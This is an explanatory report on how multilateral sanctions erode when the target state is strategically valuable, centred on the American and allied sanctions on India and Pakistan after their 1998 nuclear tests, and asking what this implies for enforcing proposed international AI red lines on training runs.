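# How Quickly Multilateral Sanctions Erode When the Target State Is Strategically Valuable

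## What sanctions are, how they erode and what an AI red line would forbid

A sanction is a restriction that one or more governments place on another country, its leaders or its firms to change or punish that country's conduct. Governments usually restrict trade, loans, aid, arms sales or travel. Researchers call the government imposing the sanction the sender and the country subject to it the target. The term is used loosely. United States law has no single definition of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sanctions Primer* (2023), and American measures called sanctions also affect diplomatic ties and military aid.

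The number of sanctions programmes in force rose from about 200 to about 600 in the decade to 2023, according to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues' *Economic Sanctions* (2024), which draws on a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The United States accounts for almost half of all cases in most years and had sanctions on 113 countries in 2023. The European Union comes next, with about a tenth of cases. Russia, Britain and China each had sanctions on roughly fifty countries.

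### Kinds of sanction and kinds of sender

A country can impose sanctions by stopping aid, refusing loans, voting against loans from international lenders, banning imports or exports, freezing assets, barring officials from travelling, or ending arms sales. It can also refuse export licences, the permits firms need to ship sensitive goods such as dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026), the State Department handles arms sales and aid, the Treasury handles dollar payments and the American vote at international lenders, and the Commerce Department handles export licences. A single American "sanction" therefore often combines several measures, which different departments can loosen at different times.

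Many states restrict exports of sensitive technology to whole groups of countries as a standing policy. PBS's *What Are Economic Sanctions?* notes that discussions of sanctions often leave out these general controls because they are not punitive. Refusing an export licence counts as a sanction only when it responds to something the target did. If a state already cannot buy a product, a sender cannot punish it by withholding the sale.

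Total trade bans are rare. Since 2003 they have applied to less than 0.1 percent of country pairs, and about 80 percent of sanction regimes do not restrict trade. Felbermayr and colleagues observe that senders are less likely to lift financial and travel sanctions, possibly because these burden the sender so little. A study they summarise only partly supports this pattern, because it finds that senders more often give up on travel sanctions as well as trade sanctions.

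The loosest legal form of cooperation between senders is a set of parallel national sanctions, in which each government acts under its own law, at about the same time and for the same reason, and can stop when it likes. Most of the penalties on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests were of this kind. In a joint sanction, senders agree on common measures and decide together when to ease them, as the members of the European Union do. Researchers call it defection when a sender leaves a joint sanction early, stops enforcing it or sells the target what the others withhold. To stop outsiders from filling the gap, some senders also impose secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties for dealing with the target.

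A UN mandate is the strongest form of sanction. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures short of force that bind every member state. In their encyclopedia entry *United Nations*, Charron and Speirs (2025) count 31 mandatory regimes since 1966. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) listed 14 in force at the end of 2023, most combining an arms embargo, a travel ban and an asset freeze.

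Any of the Council's five permanent members can use its veto to end sanctions that need renewal or to block tighter ones. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of the sanctions on Mali, where a Russian security company was operating. Russia's own draft, which would have kept the sanctions but dropped the independent experts who monitored them, won too few votes, and the sanctions lapsed. The same divisions have kept the sanctions on North Korea unchanged. China and Russia vetoed a tightening in May 2022, and a Chinese draft to ease the sanctions, circulated in October 2021, never came to a vote for lack of support.

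### How a sanction ends

A sanction may end because the target complies, or by capitulation, where the sender lifts it although the target has not met the demand. It may also remain formally in place while nobody enforces it.

Compliance is the goal that senders announce, but it is the outcome they get least reliably. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) cites a dataset in which only around 30 percent of imposed sanctions end with the sender's goal wholly or partly met. Felbermayr and colleagues report total or partial success for about 40 percent of sanctions in defence of human rights. However, their database takes outcomes from the senders' own documents and announcements, and a government that wants to drop a sanction has an incentive to call it a success. Felbermayr and colleagues urge caution about such declarations when they come after many years.

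Capitulation by the sender has different causes from compliance by the target. *The termination of international sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) used a competing-risks model, which estimates separately how likely a sanction is to end in each of several ways. Compliance was more likely when the target had a weak economy and political turmoil. Capitulation was more likely when sender and target were politically aligned, and when the sender changed its leader. Most earlier work combined all endings and so mixed up the two sets of causes.

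Sanctions that survive only on paper are the hardest to count. The UN measures against Libya were dormant before the Security Council formally lifted them, and some measures against China fell out of use without any decision to end them. One possible reason, based on the game-theoretic model in *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2014), is that a sender often has an incentive not to enforce its sanctions laws against its own firms. Enforcement can also fail because a powerful state stops the monitors from working. In May 2023 the UN panel of experts on the Central African Republic reported that Russia had sent weapons and aircraft there without proper notification. In August Russia put a six-month hold on appointments to the panel, and the panel stopped functioning. According to Security Council Report, the sanctions themselves remained in force.

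Senders also have reasons to keep a sanction that has failed to change the target's behaviour. It may still deny the target money or equipment, or mark the target's conduct as unacceptable. Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert judged UN sanctions effective at coercing a change of behaviour 10 percent of the time, at constraining the target 27 percent of the time, and at signalling disapproval also 27 percent of the time.

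### Three dates in place of one

Erosion is the weakening of a sanction while the conduct it punishes continues. It can be dated at three points, separately for each sender, because partners rarely ease sanctions at the same time. The first exemption is when a sender first removes a class of goods, loans or people from the sanction by law or rule. The end of most measures is when it has dropped most of what it imposed. Final removal is when nothing is left.

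A waiver, unlike an exemption, is a legally authorized executive decision not to apply a sanction that remains in the statute. In the United States, Congress often grants the president this power in the sanctions law itself. A waiver can remove nearly all of a sanction's force while the law stays in place, so the end of most measures depends more on what the sender applies than on what its statutes contain.

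Sanctions on Zimbabwe eased in stages that a single end date would hide. In 2002 the European Union responded to human rights violations by imposing an arms embargo, halting development cooperation, and placing visa bans and asset freezes on senior figures. It began removing people and companies from the list in 2010 and suspended the aid sanctions in 2012. In 2013, after Zimbabwe adopted a new constitution, it suspended the rest except for the measures against President Robert Mugabe and his wife. The first removals from the list came after eight years and the suspension of most measures after eleven, but a suspension is provisional, so the sanctions had not been finally removed. Eight years, eleven years and "still in force" are therefore all defensible answers to how long they lasted. The United States eased its own sanctions on a different schedule.

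The Zimbabwean dates also need careful reading because part of the easing rewarded partial compliance. Grauvogel and Attia describe a government that had entered a power-sharing agreement with the opposition and changed its constitution. Dates alone cannot distinguish such rewards from erosion, so one has to ask at each step whether the target was still doing what the sender had set out to punish.

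Easing can also be reversed. The European Union lifted sanctions on Fiji and Togo and later reimposed them on the same grounds. The United States loosened its restrictions on Cuba under Barack Obama and tightened them again under Donald Trump. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023) takes account of such changes with a dataset that records how sanctions are gradually adapted and ended. The dataset is built from official documents, whereas earlier ones relied on media reports.

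Felbermayr and colleagues report that, among sanctions that have ended, those from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average and those from the 2010s lasted 2.7 years. This difference does not show that sanctions now erode five times as fast, because the averages leave out sanctions still in place. A sanction from 2015 counts only if it ended by 2023, which rules out a long duration, while one from 1955 has had almost seventy years to end. Of the sanctions begun in the 2020s, 95 percent were still in place, so the averages exclude them.

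The three dates also help determine the punishment interval, the time from when a penalty starts until what it took away is restored. A state that lost its loans for six months and its access to missile parts for ten years has two punishment intervals, and its finance ministry may mainly remember the shorter one.

### Strategic value

Strategic value is what a sender would gain in security, trade or diplomacy from good relations with the target. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they use proxies: how much aid the sender gave the target, whether the two are allied, how often they vote the same way at the United Nations, and how much they trade. Political alignment, which Attia and colleagues link to capitulation, is a proxy of this kind, but it is narrower than strategic value because a sender may badly need a country that votes against it at every UN session.

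The other stand-ins for strategic value have weaknesses too. Sanctions may themselves reduce aid, so only aid from before the breach is informative. Alliances change slowly, while a war on the target's border can raise its value within days. Trade measures commercial loss but not the value of military bases, overflight rights or intelligence. Quantitative studies therefore probably understate how much strategic value matters when it changes suddenly, and the dated record of a single episode is better evidence in those cases.

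Felbermayr and colleagues conclude that sanctions do large and often lasting economic damage to targets but little to senders, partly because senders tend to be much bigger and choose measures that suit them. They add that a sender may even gain when the target is a key producer of something the sender also produces well, because trade can shift towards the sender. The United States, for example, may gain from sanctions on Iranian or Russian oil.

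### What an AI red line would forbid

An AI red line is an AI capability, use or act of development that states agree to forbid. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. It divides red lines into uses, such as giving an AI system nuclear launch authority, and behaviours, such as a system copying itself without human authorisation. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the product of a series of international dialogues among scientists, has a similar list: self-replication or self-improvement without approval, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of developers or regulators.

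A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Chips process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A run's size is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). If 10,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, the total would be about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real runs achieve less than their chips' maximum because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

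A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer must report a run or may not carry it out. In its statement, IDAIS asks governments to register models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds", but it gives no figure and does not propose banning runs by size. None of the examples in the *Global Call* depends on training compute either, so a ban on training runs above a threshold would go further than both texts. Such a ban is appealing because inspectors can in principle count chips and hours before a model exists, whereas a dangerous behaviour may appear only afterwards. Computation measures what went into a model, however, and a model trained below the threshold may still have an ability that the red line was meant to prevent.

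The two documents contain little on penalties for states. The *Global Call* expects national governments to punish violations within their own jurisdictions and an international body to verify compliance, which leaves open what happens when the violator is itself a government. IDAIS goes further and would make a country's access to global markets conditional on domestic rules that pass an international audit. That amounts to a standing trade sanction, which other states would have to maintain against a country whose market they might want.

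Suppose a forbidden training run is worth G to the state that carries it out, and the penalty costs that state c a year. The penalty leaves the state worse off only if it lasts longer than G/c years. If G/c is five and exemptions halve the yearly cost after the first year, the penalty must last longer than nine years. Early exemptions can therefore make a penalty too weak even if it isn't formally removed for many years.

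Even a lasting penalty comes after the violation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviours that lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and calls for developers to prove safety beforehand. A training run, like a nuclear test, is over by the time other states respond. A sanction can still affect the next run, the use of the finished model, and the calculations of other governments that are watching. But sanctions typically involve a large sender and a much smaller target economy, and a state able to carry out a frontier training run, one at the leading edge of the technology, is unlikely to be small or easy to do without.

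## The sanctions on India and Pakistan after the 1998 nuclear tests

India carried out five underground nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with six on 28 and 30 May. Both had far smaller economies than the United States, the main sender, and Pakistan was close to default on $32 billion of foreign debt. These conditions favored lasting sanctions, but the United States made its first exemption after two months and dropped most of its civilian penalties after six. It waived nearly all the rest in September 2001, although both countries still had their weapons and neither had signed the treaty the senders had told them to sign.

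### What the Glenn Amendment required

The American sanctions were automatic. The Glenn Amendment, section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act, requires the president to impose sanctions on any "non-nuclear-weapon state" that explodes a nuclear device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, Congress first passed a version in 1977 and rewrote it in 1994. The definition of "non-nuclear-weapon state" comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and covers every country that had not tested before 1 January 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it could never qualify as a nuclear-weapon state.

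The law listed seven penalties. The president had to end foreign aid, arms sales and arms export licences, military financing, and credit or guarantees from US government agencies. The president also had to ban exports of specified sensitive goods and technology. US representatives had to oppose loans from international lenders such as the World Bank, and US banks could no longer lend to the target's government. Humanitarian aid, food and certain intelligence transactions were exempt.

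The law contained no waiver for sanctions already in force and no condition for ending them. The president could only delay the penalties for up to 30 days, during which Congress could vote on a waiver by a fast procedure. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*India Sets Off 2 More Blasts; U.S. Levies Sanctions*) that President Bill Clinton had left Washington ready to use that delay, but he changed his mind after news stories portrayed him as wavering. He signed the order against India on 13 May and the one against Pakistan on 30 May. By skipping the delay he apparently also gave up the fast procedure, so only ordinary legislation could soften the penalties. Diamond, in *India Conducts Nuclear Tests; Pakistan Follows Suit*, expected them to remain a long-term part of American policy unless India and Pakistan made substantial concessions.

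No president had used the amendment before, and officials had no regulations for applying it. On 18 June they published their plan and a list of aims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, the United States wanted India and Pakistan to stop testing, sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) at once and without conditions, and not deploy or test nuclear missiles. It also wanted them to restrain exports of sensitive technology, reduce tensions over Kashmir, and join talks on a treaty to end production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs.

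Enforcement was uneven from the start. The State Department said repeatedly that an executive order would ban American bank loans to the two governments, but the president never issued one. For six months the banks decided for themselves what the law meant. The Commerce Department was stricter. In November 1998 it named more than 200 Indian and nearly 100 Pakistani organisations on its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers to whom American firms may ship listed goods only with a licence. For most of these organisations, officials would refuse licences by default.

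### Which states joined in

The other senders acted under their own laws, and few went as far as the United States. Japan halted about $30 million in grants to India on 13 May and froze new loans the next day, reportedly worth nearly $1 billion. It applied the same measures to Pakistan later that month. Canada recalled its high commissioner from India, cancelled consultations on $54.5 million of aid, suspended trade talks and banned military exports. Sweden and Denmark suspended development aid, and Germany suspended planned aid talks. Australia and New Zealand withdrew their ambassadors for consultations. The Congressional Research Service counts Australia and the Netherlands among the countries that announced economic sanctions on India. Britain, France, Russia and China condemned the tests but imposed no national sanctions.

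The only joint measure was a hold on international loans. The United States has too few votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to block a loan alone, so it needed the rest of the G-8, the group of large industrial countries that then included Russia. At the G-8 summit in Birmingham on 16 and 17 May, it got only a statement condemning India's tests. On 12 June the G-8 foreign ministers agreed to hold up all loans to the two countries except those for humanitarian purposes (also called "basic human needs"). Britain, France and Russia thus helped to penalise India and Pakistan after all, but without hurting their own trade. China did not take part because it opposed sanctions as a general policy.

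The World Bank had already postponed votes on $865 million of loans to India on 26 May, as the news agency IPS reported in *World Bank Postpones India Loans* (1998). The money was for the national electricity grid ($450 million), highways in the state of Haryana ($275 million), renewable energy ($130 million) and a tractor factory ($10 million). The postponement was potentially the most serious penalty India faced, because the World Bank and similar lenders supplied about 70 percent of its foreign borrowing.

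The exception for basic human needs was flexible, however. An Indian minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in 2000 that the World Bank applied no formal definition of the term (*World Bank Loan to Infrastructure Projects*). On 25 June 1998, 43 days after the American sanctions began, the Bank approved $543.2 million for the state of Andhra Pradesh. According to *US clears $ 543.2 m World Bank aid to AP*, on the Indian news site Rediff, the loan paid for health, education, nutrition and rural development and supported reforms of the state's public spending. The Asian Development Bank also kept lending to India, although some of its directors withheld support for projects outside the exempt category, a finance minister told the Lok Sabha.

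### How the United States lifted its measures

The table counts days from each country's own starting date.

| Step | Date | Days since India's penalties began (13 May 1998) | Days since Pakistan's began (30 May 1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for farm credit becomes law | 14 July 1998 | 62 | 45 |
| Brownback I gives the president a one-year waiver power | 21 October 1998 | 161 | 144 |
| Clinton announces easing of most civilian measures | 7 November 1998 | 178 | 161 |
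| Brownback II gives the president a permanent waiver power | 25 October 1999 | 530 | 513 |
| President George W. Bush waives the remaining test sanctions | 22 September 2001 | 1,228 | 1,211 |

Pressure from American wheat growers led to the first easing of the sanctions. The Glenn Amendment exempted food but not the government credit that paid for it, and Pakistan bought its American wheat almost entirely with export guarantees. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat and was due to hold a tender in mid-July. Growers from the Pacific Northwest could not take part unless the law changed, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon warned that they were "six days away from a disaster". The Senate skipped the usual committee review and voted 98-0 to exempt Agriculture Department financing for about a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*. The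 same law permanently exempted medicine and fertiliser. Members of the House hardly mentioned nuclear weapons in their debate. Clinton signed the law on 14 July, the Pakistani tender for 365,000 tonnes closed the next day, and American farmers won the contract.

The Senate bill had originally let the president waive other sanctions as well, but its sponsors removed that part after Glenn threatened to filibuster. The day after the House passed the wheat bill, while Glenn was away training for a space shuttle flight, the Senate added much the same waiver power to another bill. The amendment, by Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican who chaired the subcommittee on South Asia, became law in October as the India-Pakistan Relief Act, or Brownback I. For one year the president could waive the Glenn penalties on aid, government credit, bank loans and international lending, but not those on arms sales,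 military financing and sensitive exports.

Clinton announced on 7 November 1998 that he would use the new power. He suspended two of the Glenn Amendment's seven penalties, those on government credit and private bank loans. He also restored some foreign aid programmes and reopened military training for officers of both countries, but relaxed American opposition to international loans only for Pakistan. The penalties on arms sales, military financing and sensitive exports continued. After six months, less than half of the package had gone if counted by category, but a much larger share if measured by the money involved. The credit penalty had cut India off from $300 million in American investment guarantees, which covered $10.2 billion of projects, and from $500 million of current export-credit business. The article *Feasible deals with India and Pakistan after the nuclear tests* describes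 the sanctions as effectively on hold within six months of the tests.

In the White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998), Clinton's press secretary gave two reasons for the decision. The first was that both countries had declared a moratorium on testing, promised tighter export controls and told the UN General Assembly that they would move towards joining the CTBT by September 1999. The second was Pakistan's financial emergency. The United States had decided in July not to obstruct Pakistan's negotiations with the IMF, and it now agreed to let other development banks lend in support of an IMF rescue. Officials feared that a financial collapse would strengthen Islamic radicals or tempt a bankrupt government to sell nuclear technology.

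Soon afterwards Clinton agreed to give Pakistan $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods to settle a debt over 28 F-16 fighters. Pakistan had paid part of the price, but the Pressler Amendment, an earlier law against its nuclear programme, had blocked delivery since 1990. The settlement did not itself lift the 1998 sanctions, but it benefited a government they were meant to punish, and almost nobody in Congress objected.

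Brownback II, which Congress attached to the defence spending bill for 2000, removed the time limit on the president's power to waive sanctions and extended that power to all the Glenn penalties and the older sanctions on Pakistan. To lift the military and export measures, the president had to certify that keeping them would not serve national security. Any waiver would lapse if the country tested again. An earlier draft would have suspended the sanctions for five years, but the State Department preferred to let the president choose when to waive them, because it hoped to bargain with each waiver.

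In the months before the vote, India had published a draft doctrine for launching nuclear weapons from land, sea and air, and Pakistan had sent forces across the line of control at Kargil, in Kashmir. Both had tested missiles able to carry nuclear warheads. A conference committee approved the bill on 11 October 1999, and the Pakistani army overthrew the elected government the next day. The two houses passed it on 13 and 14 October. Only one member of Congress questioned on the floor whether to give Pakistan relief at that moment.

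The coup did affect how Clinton used the new power. On 27 October he renewed the whole civilian package for India, but for Pakistan he waived only the penalties on farm credit and private bank loans. Pakistan did not get back the American export credit, investment guarantees and officer training that had resumed in November 1998. Another law now barred aid to Pakistan because its army had deposed an elected leader. Pakistan therefore had less relief at the end of 1999 than a year before, an exception to the general easing of sanctions. The old waivers had expired on 21 October, so the civilian sanctions on both countries were formally back in force for six days.

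Officials shortened the Entity List more slowly. In Brownback II, Congress had declared that controls on nearly 300 Indian and Pakistani organisations did not serve American security, and that the list should cover only those contributing directly to weapons of mass destruction or missiles. The Commerce Department removed 51 Indian organisations in March 2000 or March 2001 (the Congressional Research Service's account gives both dates). The department also began to presume approval instead of refusal for less sensitive goods.

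President George W. Bush took office in January 2001 wanting closer relations with India. His deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, visited in May and August and spoke publicly of fully normal relations. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff went in May to discuss military ties, according to a later Congressional Research Service report on the lifting of the sanctions. On 24 August, Senator Joseph Biden, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, urged Bush to lift the remaining economic measures on India. On 5 September, 50 members of the House wrote in support of removing sanctions. Bush also made a small exception for Pakistan on 9 August, allowing it to buy helicopter and armoured-vehicle parts and ammunition for its UN peacekeepers in Sierra Leone.

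The attacks of 11 September hastened the end of the test sanctions. Pakistan bordered Afghanistan, where the United States was about to go to war, and on 22 September Bush waived all the remaining test sanctions on both countries, along with the older nuclear sanctions on Pakistan. Wagner reports in *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan* that officials had already been acknowledging for several weeks that relief for India was coming. They had delayed it because they wanted to treat both countries together and had not decided what to do about Pakistan, a question the attacks settled.

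Relief for Pakistan then went well beyond the 1998 sanctions. Two days later the United States rescheduled $379 million of Pakistani debt, which cleared the arrears that had blocked aid. In October Congress let the president waive the sanctions imposed after the coup. The administration put together $600 million in aid for Pakistan, and its 2003 budget request included $50 million in military financing each for India and Pakistan. Four Indian and 20 Pakistani organisations and their subsidiaries were still on the Entity List after the September waiver. Nuclear suppliers did not exempt India from their ban on civil nuclear trade until 2008.

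### When the partners and the World Bank resumed

Some partners kept their civilian measures for far longer than the United States did.

| Sender | Resumption with India | Days from 13 May 1998 | Resumption with Pakistan | Days from 30 May 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, beyond basic needs | First power loan, 18 February 1999 | 281 | $350 million loan, January 1999 | about 230 |
| Sweden | Partly, by 4 August 2000 | 814 at most | No date known | – |
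| Canada | 20 March 2001, except military exports | 1,042 | 1 October 2001, except military exports | 1,220 |
| Japan | 26 October 2001 | 1,262 | 26 October 2001 | 1,245 |

The dates for Germany, Denmark and Australia are less clear. When a member of parliament asked which countries had lifted their bans and resumed financing Indian projects, the government named only Sweden and the United States, both as partial cases (Lok Sabha, *Foreign Assistance to Indian Projects*, 2000).

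Joint opposition to lending to India weakened at the World Bank one loan at a time. Aslam (1999) reported in *World Bank OK's Power Loan for India* that the board approved $210 million for Andhra Pradesh's electricity system after the United States said it would neither support nor oppose the loan. An American official called this a one-time exception, according to Rediff, and $1.7 billion of other proposed loans stayed frozen. But on 25 April 2000 the board approved loans for financial and electricity reform in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. The Indian finance minister placed these loans outside the basic-needs category in the Lok Sabha's *Lifting of Ban on World Bank Loan* (2000). The United States voted against some of that month's loans, Rediff reported, but they passed anyway.

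The infrastructure loans that the Bank had negotiated before the tests were delayed longest. Four of them, for the grid, renewable energy and highways in two states, were worth $1.236 billion together. The Bank approved the renewable-energy loan in June 2000, but the other three were still pending that August. The freeze held up particular projects long after overall lending had recovered. Over the same twelve months, the Bank approved about $1.6 billion for India, including $516 million for national highways.

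Sanctions on India cost Canada little, since India took only 0.1 percent of its exports. Rubinoff (2002), in *Canada's Re-engagement with India*, writes that no state reacted more harshly or kept up self-defeating sanctions for longer. Japan's measures lasted longer, however, ending seven months after Canada resumed aid and ministerial visits with India. Rubinoff attributes the persistence of Canada's sanctions mainly to Lloyd Axworthy, the foreign minister, who felt that India had deceived him. Axworthy left office in the autumn of 2000. His successor, John Manley, regarded India as an important emerging market and announced the resumption on 20 March 2001, a date that the Indian government confirmed to the Lok Sabha. Canada's shift followed a change of minister, which resembles the link that Attia and colleagues found between new leaders and capitulation.

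In Pakistan's case, Canada kept its sanctions until 1 October 2001, then lifted nearly all of them as a reward for Pakistan's support against terrorism and offered to forgive up to C$447 million of loans, according to *Canada lifts sanctions* (2001) in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

Japan was the last to lift its sanctions. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan stated in its *Announcement by the Chief Cabinet Secretary on Discontinuation of Measures* (2001) that the measures had achieved their purpose to the extent that both countries had kept their moratoria and promised strict export controls. It also mentioned the coalition against terrorism, Pakistan's stability and India's role in the region. Japan had reportedly told Pakistan in 1998 that aid would resume only once it signed the CTBT. Pakistan had not signed, but the announcement only urged both countries to do so and warned that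 Japan might restore the measures if matters worsened. *After U.S., Tokyo Lifts Economic Sanctions* (Kakuchi, 2001) reported that critics in Tokyo thought the government was following American policy. Japan acted five weeks after Bush's waiver, which fits that view. In December it promised India 56 billion yen for a power plant and the Delhi metro.

### What the sanctions cost and what they won

On the day the sanctions began, Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, said they could cost India as much as $20 billion, depending on how much it tried to borrow. The US International Trade Commission later studied the effects at the request of a House committee. Rediff's *Sanctions Have Little Impact On India, Pak* (1999) reported that the commission put the cost at as little as $320 million for India and $57 million for Pakistan. Japanese, European and Asian suppliers had replaced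 American ones. These are low-end figures, and the commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* concerned the American penalties, so they do not include the cost of Japan's frozen loans.

The cost was so low partly because the American measures affected little aid or trade. India was due to receive $54.3 million in American development aid in 1998, but $36.3 million of that was exempt, as was about $92 million in food aid. It lost about $12 million in direct aid, $9 million in housing guarantees and a few million dollars from earlier years. The United States exported about $5.2 billion a year to India and Pakistan. Export controls would automatically block only $7 million of this and place another $94.7 million under a presumption of denial, about 2 percent in total.

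Lending mattered more. World Bank lending to India fell from $1,068 million in the financial year to June 1998 to $400 million in the next, according to *India* (1999) in the magazine Down To Earth. The drop is somewhat exaggerated because the earlier year includes $543.2 million that the Bank approved for Andhra Pradesh after the tests. The Bank also kept paying out on existing projects. India's currency fell and foreign investors lost confidence, but it is hard to say how much of this damage came from sanctions, because the Asian financial crisis was under way and the new government had done little to reform the economy.

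Pakistan was much more exposed than India. It borrowed $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year from commercial banks, about half of it from American banks, and the Asian Development Bank, its largest donor, suspended consideration of $450 million in new aid after the tests. The IMF broke off talks at the end of June 1998, and by January Pakistan's reserves covered only a few weeks of imports. The most serious threat was default, which a trade estimate of $57 million does not capture, and the senders gave this as their reason for easing the sanctions.

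India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, said after the 2001 waiver that the sanctions had not mattered to the economy, apart from some defence supplies. He had an interest in saying so, but the American figures are consistent with his claim. Pakistan's military was more affected by the ban on spare parts, according to an American official quoted by Wagner.

The political gains were partial, and the sanctioning states probably credited their sanctions with too much. India said on 13 May that its series of tests was complete, and both governments announced moratoria shortly after testing, before the sanctions could have had much effect. Yet in November 1998 the White House described the moratoria as responses to months of American diplomacy. Both governments kept to the moratoria, and in July 1998 both agreed to negotiate on a fissile material treaty. Sanctions relief may have helped secure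 Pakistan's agreement, which reportedly depended on the American promise not to obstruct its IMF talks.

The senders obtained only statements of intent on the CTBT. India's prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, told the UN in September 1998 that India was ready to bring its discussions on the treaty to a successful conclusion. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, promised adherence, but only in conditions free from coercion. Neither country had signed by September 1999, the date both had mentioned, and a month later Congress made the waiver power permanent. Both countries also went on testing missiles, contrary to another American demand. Judged by the aims of June 1998, the senders capitulated on the treaty and on missiles when they ended the sanctions, although they could point to an end to nuclear testing.

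### What the dates show about the causes

Four of the five steps in the American timeline came before the attacks of 11 September 2001, so that security emergency cannot explain them. Most civilian relief came nearly three years before the attacks. Compliance by India and Pakistan also explains little after the first few months, because Congress loosened the sanctions further in October 1999, just after both countries had missed the date they had given for joining the test ban.

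Pressure from domestic business fits the early dates much better. Wheat growers obtained their exemption the day before an auction. The penalties on credit, which hurt companies most, were lifted next. Boeing, for example, was counting on $200 million of government export credit to sell ten aircraft to an Indian airline. The ban on arms sales harmed few Americans, since India was expected to order only about $230,000 of arms a year through the American government's military sales programme, and it lasted about seven times as long as the penalties on credit. That fits the explanation Felbermayr and colleagues suggested for long-lived financial and travel sanctions.

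Cost to American firms may not be the only reason for that difference. Controls on missile and nuclear technology also slowed the weapons programmes, so officials had a reason to keep the controls whether or not they still worked as a punishment. Congress had also excluded these controls from the first waiver law. The dates alone do not show how much each of these factors mattered.

The influence of the Indian-American lobby is harder to judge. The community grew from 387,000 people in 1980 to over 1.2 million in 1997, and by mid-1999 the India caucus in the House had 115 members. This helps explain why so few legislators defended the sanctions on India, but not the wheat exemption, which mattered mainly for sales to Pakistan. Pakistan had no caucus, and its diaspora in America was a tenth as large. The India caucus may have made relief for Pakistan harder. The Clinton administration pursued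 both Brownback amendments in the Senate, where Pakistan had more supporters, and so avoided a separate vote in the House.

India's strategic value to the United States rose gradually, as its economy opened after 1991 and some members of Congress came to see it as a counterweight to China. By August 2001 this had brought the Bush administration close to lifting the remaining measures, and the 11 September attacks probably advanced the decision by weeks or months. Pakistan's value had been falling because of the coup and its support for the Taliban, but it rose within days of the attacks. Biden had earlier wanted concerns about Chinese missile technology resolved before any waiver for Pakistan. The United States waived Pakistan's test sanctions on 22 September anyway, while three Pakistani organisations, including the defence ministry, were still under separate missile sanctions.

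## The view that penalties give way when the violator is needed as an ally

The United States lifted its nuclear-test sanctions on Pakistan eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On one view, penalties on useful countries usually end this way. A sanctioning state punishes a breach only as long as it values the punishment more than the target's help. The penalty can therefore end even if the target continues the forbidden conduct and the sanctioning state still disapproves of it.

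### The commitment problem

Before a breach, a sender has good reason to threaten a long penalty, because if the threat works, the sender never has to carry it out. After a breach, the threat has failed, and the sender has to decide each year whether to accept the losses the penalty causes it. Economists call this a time-consistency problem, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best policy to carry out.

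Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, found that political pressure weakens enforcement at the IMF, which pays out its loans in instalments on condition that the borrower reforms its economy. The rich countries that supply most of the Fund's money want it to enforce those conditions, since a lender that never does so rewards bad policy. But when they fear that cutting off a loan would destabilise an ally, or want to send peacekeepers to a neighbouring country, they press the Fund to go easy, and borrowers learn to expect it.

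The argument can be written as an inequality. Let R be what the sender gains in a year from its reputation for punishing, and T the trade that it loses that year because of the penalty. Let V be the rest of the target's strategic value, meaning the military and diplomatic help that the sender gives up. The sender keeps the penalty as long as

R > T + V

R is the same whichever state broke the rule, because other governments are watching in every case, but T and V depend on the target. A sender may therefore threaten two states with the same penalty, then punish the unimportant one for years and let the valuable one off within months.

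The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the point. R is 10 units a year throughout.

| Target | T | V | T + V | Does the sender keep the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with few ties to the sender | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Large trading partner in peacetime | 4 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| The same partner during a war on its border | 4 | 9 | 13 | No |
| The same partner after the war | 4 | 2 | 6 | Yes |

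The prediction in the last row distinguishes this view from simple fatigue. A sender that dropped the penalty because it needed the target as an ally would restore it after the war if the target was still breaking the rule, whereas a sender that had merely tired of punishing would not.

The target can also anticipate that the penalty will be lifted early. If it would accept up to five years of the penalty in return for the breach, a threat of ten years should deter it, but only if it believes the threat. If it expects relief after two years, it will go ahead with the breach.

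Nobody can observe R directly, so the inequality is easy to abuse. Whenever a sender lifts a penalty, a defender of the view can say that T + V must have exceeded R. A fair test needs either many cases, with measures of strategic value chosen in advance, or a single case in which the target's value rose and fell while its conduct stayed the same. Stone's work on the IMF is a test of the first kind, and Pakistan between 1979 and 1990 comes close to the second.

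### A model of the IMF as a punisher

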